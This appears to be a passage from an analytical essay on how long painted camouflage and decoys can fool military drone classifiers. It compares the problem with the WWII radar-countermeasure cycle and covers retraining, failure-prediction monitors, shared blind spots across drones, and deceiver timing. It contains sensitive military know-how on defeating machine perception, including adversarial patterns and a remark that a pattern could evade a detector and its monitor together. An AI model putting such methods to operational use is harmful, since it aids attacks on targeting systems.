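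In the US Navy's exercise with its mine classifiers, the last three steps together took less than a week. The SN-2 radar took far longer, but the first German answer to chaff, a running commentary that needed no new equipment, was at least as quick. Retraining makes an equipment change about as fast as a change of tactics.

### The case for shorter lives

A correction to a classifier can reach every unit in the same form. German radar operators each learned individually to tell aircraft from chaff, and American tests found that experienced operators could work through several times as much jamming as novices. By contrast, a drone with the corrected classifier recognises the disguise as well as any other drone with the same classifier, camera and computer.

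Unlike German radars, a new version of a classifier also doesn't have to compete for factory space, and an army that can make one copy can make 10,000.

Recorded data also helps. A drone's video may still show a truck that its classifier missed, so engineers can run the retrained classifier on the same footage and count how many more trucks it finds. Analysts in 1945 had no such test for radar countermeasures.

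Zhang and colleagues showed that, in a simple case, retraining can restore almost all of the performance a classifier loses to deception. They trained a classifier to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that return a strong echo, on top of the vehicles. The classifier's score fell from 57 to 32, then rose to 56 after retraining on images with reflectors. The test was easy because every reflector was in the middle of a vehicle in both the training and the test images, whereas real crews would put them in different places.

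Decoys may stop working especially quickly. A decoy works by producing a false alarm, and once someone finds out that the target is fake, engineers have a new training example. A disguise that hides a truck produces no alarm for anyone to investigate.

Some deceptions may not work on software. CSIS reports that Ukrainian target-recognition software can recognize decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but the same study also lists decoys and camouflage among the main problems for such software.

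Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that any particular paint scheme would have only a brief shelf life. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that a deceiver can use an attack only once if the other side discovers it, because retraining against a specific example is so easy. That fairly describes a well-run service with plenty of pictures and a good connection to its drones, but it is too strong as a general rule. Discovering a pattern does not update every drone, and in the experiment with patterned car roofs, ordinary retraining recovered less than half of the lost performance.

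### The case for longer lives

On the first night over Hamburg, German operators could see that something was wrong because false echoes filled their screens. A classifier that misses a painted truck gives the same output as it would for an empty road, so the deception can take longer to notice. The faster steps of the cycle can't begin until someone does.

Civilian software gives a rough idea of how long that can take. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented AI failures and found that 19 had set off no alert. People discovered them through audits, manual reviews or users' complaints. The median time to detection depended on the type of failure:

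- **Infrastructure faults:** 2 hours.
- **Model drift**, in which a model gets worse as its inputs change: 120 hours, or five days.
- **Faults in the evaluation itself:** 720 hours, or 30 days.

New paint on enemy trucks most resembles model drift, but the figure for drift comes from only four incidents. The collection also omits undiscovered failures, so the true detection times are probably longer. Missed trucks may take longer still to discover, because a bank's customers complain when its software fails them, but an enemy driver has no reason to report that a classifier missed his truck.

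People can also miss a problem for months, as the RAF did with the SN-2 radar and with German fighters homing on Monica. Machine perception makes unnoticed failures like these more common, especially on drones that send back no video.

### Can software detect its own misses?

Engineers have developed checks that warn when a classifier is given something unfamiliar, but Montoya and colleagues point out that many of these checks score only the objects a detector reports, so they can't give a warning when it reports nothing. In one set of images, a detector found no objects in 59% of cases, so under the standard measures the checks were in effect tested only on the other 41%.

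The same experiments give some reason for hope about painted trucks. The detectors located unfamiliar objects more easily when they resembled the training categories, but also more easily mistook them for something familiar. They more often ignored objects that were very different. A striped truck still looks much like a truck, so the software may be more likely to mislabel it than to miss it, which would at least leave a detection for the check to examine.

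Another approach is to judge the whole image. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for a detector that looks for people. The monitor converts the internal features of the detector and of DINO, a general image model, into two vectors of 64 numbers each and measures the angle between them. A large angle suggests that the detector has missed someone.

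The detector found 64.3% of people in ordinary photographs, and 84.5% in those the monitor accepted as safe at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of picture, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather, where the detection rate rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. In bad weather, the closest of these to battlefield conditions, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%.

Those figures show how far a drone could rely on the pictures the monitor accepts. An analyst looking for a new disguise has the easier task of deciding which pictures to check first. Given one picture with a missed person and one without, the monitor ranked the one with the missed person as more suspicious about 93% of the time for ordinary photographs and 80% for unfamiliar ones. Even 80% would make a search much quicker than checking pictures at random.

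The monitor has to run two large models on each picture, which may be too much for a small drone. It could check only some frames, or engineers could run it on recorded video at headquarters. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that a pattern designed to fool both models could get past the monitor. They also didn't test it on vehicles.

Armies can also train people to doubt the software. Defense One (2025) reports that a Chinese drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023. In April 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper warned that commanders could rely too much on technology. The proposed remedy included simulations with deceptions, to teach them when to overrule the AI. This should work better against decoys than against hidden trucks, because a commander can reject only the targets that the software reports.

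### When every drone has the same weakness

Suppose a painted truck has a 60% chance of escaping any one drone's classifier, and five drones pass it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If all five use the same classifier and view the truck from the same angle in the same light, they will all find it or all miss it, so the chance is 60%. Real drones view a truck from different angles, so the actual figure would fall between the two.

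The same problem affects a calculation by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that a classifier's errors in different video frames are unrelated. They found that even if a pattern fooled the classifier in 99% of frames, it would still spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. A Hornet approaching for 9 to 18 seconds would then get about three to five detections. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the classifier could easily miss the vehicle in all of them.

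Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to measure shared weakness. They look for the smallest number of attacks that will defeat a chosen share of a group of models, and divide it by the number of models in the group. For a group of ten, the result is 0.1 if one attack defeats all of them and 1 if each model needs its own.

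The first test used classifiers of handwritten digits. A group with varied designs and training methods scored substantially higher than groups that shared one design. Twenty varied classifiers were then trained on labels from a single "teacher" model. Defeating 85% of the group then took clearly fewer attacks. Attacks on individual models still succeeded about as often as before, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the change.

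This could matter in Ukraine, where many companies train classifiers on the defence ministry's pictures, and the ministry uses its own models to suggest labels. Different companies' drones might therefore share some blind spots. People correct the suggested labels, which should reduce the risk. The experiment also let attackers alter every pixel of a small picture, which is much easier than painting a truck.

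Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the usual objections to using a single algorithm for all decisions in fields such as hiring and lending, and conclude that they fail or are not decisive. An army has a further reason to worry about uniformity, because an enemy is actively looking for the weakness its drones share.

But using the same model on every drone also makes repairs faster, since engineers have only one model to retrain and test. Using different models limits how many drones a new disguise fools on the first day, but it can take longer to get all of them to recognise the disguise.

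### Old versions still in use

A classifier isn't fixed in practice until most drones have the new version. If units have stocks of older drones that will last from 0 to 30 days, spread evenly across that range, and nobody updates them by hand, half the units will have switched to the new version after 15 days.

If the new version restores all of the lost performance on each drone, the force regains half of its lost performance after those 15 days, which ends the deception's useful life. If it restores only 70%, about 71% of units need the new version to reach that halfway point, which takes 21 days. If it restores less than half, distributing it cannot end the deception's useful life, even after every unit has it.

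The old stock therefore adds two or three weeks in this example. That is longer than the Navy's update time of less than a week, but shorter than the months German gun batteries waited for anti-jamming devices.

### The deceiver designs in software but paints by hand

The deceiver can also use software. A 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article suggested that the Navy test disguises on digital pictures of its ships and aircraft before it paints anything. At 100 pictures a second, a computer could test 1,000 patterns on 100 pictures each in about 17 minutes.

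Deceptions are hard to test because the deceiver has to use a best guess at the enemy's classifier. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies often build on open-source vision models, which Russian engineers can download too. But the companies encrypt the software on their drones, so a captured drone may not reveal the finished classifier.

An attacker may need only a guess at how a classifier works to fool it. Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple classifier that correctly identified the object in a small picture 73% of the time. An attacker with an exact copy of the classifier cut this to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training pictures cut it to 18%. As in the test on handwritten digits, these attackers could change every pixel.

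Patterns that had reduced detection almost to zero on a computer worked much less well outdoors. The researchers attached printed versions to a Jeep in the desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The patterns confused the classifiers at about 100 feet but stopped working above that because the camera could no longer make out the details. Hornets patrol at up to 200 m, or about 650 feet. The researchers concluded that a pattern would have to be the size of a football field to work from realistic distances.

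That conclusion applies to finely detailed patterns. Paint that changes a truck's overall colour could still have an effect from further away. A specialist quoted in Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* expects such designs to become more important, but calls their effects "sometimes quite fragile in the real world". Saab sells camouflage, so it has little reason to exaggerate this fragility. To find out whether a pattern works, a deceiver still has to paint a truck and film it from the air.

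Crews then have to paint the rest of the trucks. If 20 crews can each paint two trucks a day, 1,000 trucks take 25 days. If the other side counters the pattern in 10 days, the crews will have painted only 400 trucks and will have to start again with a new pattern.

In the radar war, the deceiver usually had the easier job. To counter SN-2, the RAF only had to drop longer strips, while the Germans had needed months to build and fit the radar. Classifiers reverse this, because the defender can distribute a retrained classifier by copying a file, while the deceiver has to modify every vehicle. Removable covers printed in advance would restore some of the deceiver's speed. The Naval Institute article suggests a similar approach for ships, using detachable structures to change their outlines.

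The deceiver also has to notice when a disguise has stopped working. Retraining leaves no visible sign on a drone, and losing a painted truck doesn't prove that the pattern has failed, because some would have been destroyed anyway. Russian units might keep using a useless pattern for weeks, just as the RAF kept dropping the original chaff against fighters whose radar had changed.

### How often does the deception work?

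The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They show the value of L/(L + R) for different useful lives (L) and renewal times (R), both in days.

| Case | L | R | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow answer, slow replacement | 180 | 30 | 86% |
| Fast answer, slow replacement | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Fast answer, fast replacement | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Fast answer after 30 days unnoticed, slow replacement | 40 | 30 | 57% |

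Cutting a deception's useful life from 180 days to 10 hurts the deceiver badly only if replacing it still takes a month. A deceiver who can replace it in two days is almost as well off as before. Repainting 1,000 trucks in two days is unrealistic, but fitting covers already stored in the trucks might be possible in that time.

If a failure goes unnoticed for thirty days, the slow deceiver's share rises from 25% to 57%, while the fast deceiver's rises only from 83% to 95%. An army therefore gains the most from spotting disguises early when its enemy is slow to change them.

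The formula treats a deception as either working or not. Suppose paint hides 40 of every 100 trucks that drones would otherwise have found, and still hides 10 after the drones' classifier is retrained. If L is 10 and R is 30, the average over the cycle is (40 × 10 + 10 × 30)/40, or 17.5 trucks in every 100. Nearly half of that average comes from the trucks the paint still hides after retraining, which the formula ignores.

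Residual value can also be negative. If the retrained classifier learns to identify trucks by their stripes and finds 15 more in every 100 than it would if they were plain green, the average becomes (40 × 10 − 15 × 30)/40, or slightly below zero. The Russians would then have done better not to paint the stripes, even though the paint worked a quarter of the time.

The formula also doesn't account for the timing of the deception. Ten days of protection during an offensive may be worth more than 100 days on a quiet front.

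### Keeping variants in reserve

A deceiver with a replacement ready can reduce R almost to zero, as the British did with Oboe. The share of time then approaches 100% until the replacements run out. Six variants last almost three years if each works for 180 days, but only two months if each works for 10 days.

To continue indefinitely, the deceiver needs a new variant every L days, where L is the useful life of each variant. If a variant takes 30 days to design, test and produce but is useful for only 10, three teams must work in parallel. A reserve of six patterns would last 60 days if used one after another, but if they belong to the same family, the first retraining might defeat them all after 10 days.

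The defender can also keep models in reserve. Zhang and colleagues tested "shelved" models, which an army trains in advance and keeps secret until it suspects that the enemy has stolen the one in use. They divided the training pictures among three models. Against an attacker without inside knowledge, these models were right only 10–12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the pictures. The researchers therefore recommended the method only when theft was very likely.

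A deceiver who has prepared a variant still has to decide whether to hold it back. The British withheld chaff partly because they feared the Germans would copy it. Against a classifier, the greater danger is that the enemy will collect pictures of the variant and train on them. Vehicle painting is already publicly known, and engineers can use artificial images to prepare a classifier for familiar kinds of camouflage, so secrecy mainly protects designs they would not think to simulate.

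The U.S. Naval Institute article urges the Navy to start changing the appearance of its ships now, because potential enemies are already training their systems on pictures taken at sea and in port. But those enemies could photograph the new paint too. A navy that wanted to present a classifier with something it hadn't been trained on would do better to develop covers out of sight and put them on just before a battle.

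Holding a disguise in reserve is risky because the enemy may replace its classifier in the meantime, and a pattern untested against the enemy's cameras may fail when it is needed. Waiting therefore makes most sense for a short operation, such as a three-day river crossing, which a disguise with a useful life of 10 days would cover completely. It makes less sense for supply trucks, which run every day and go without the disguise's protection while it stays in storage.
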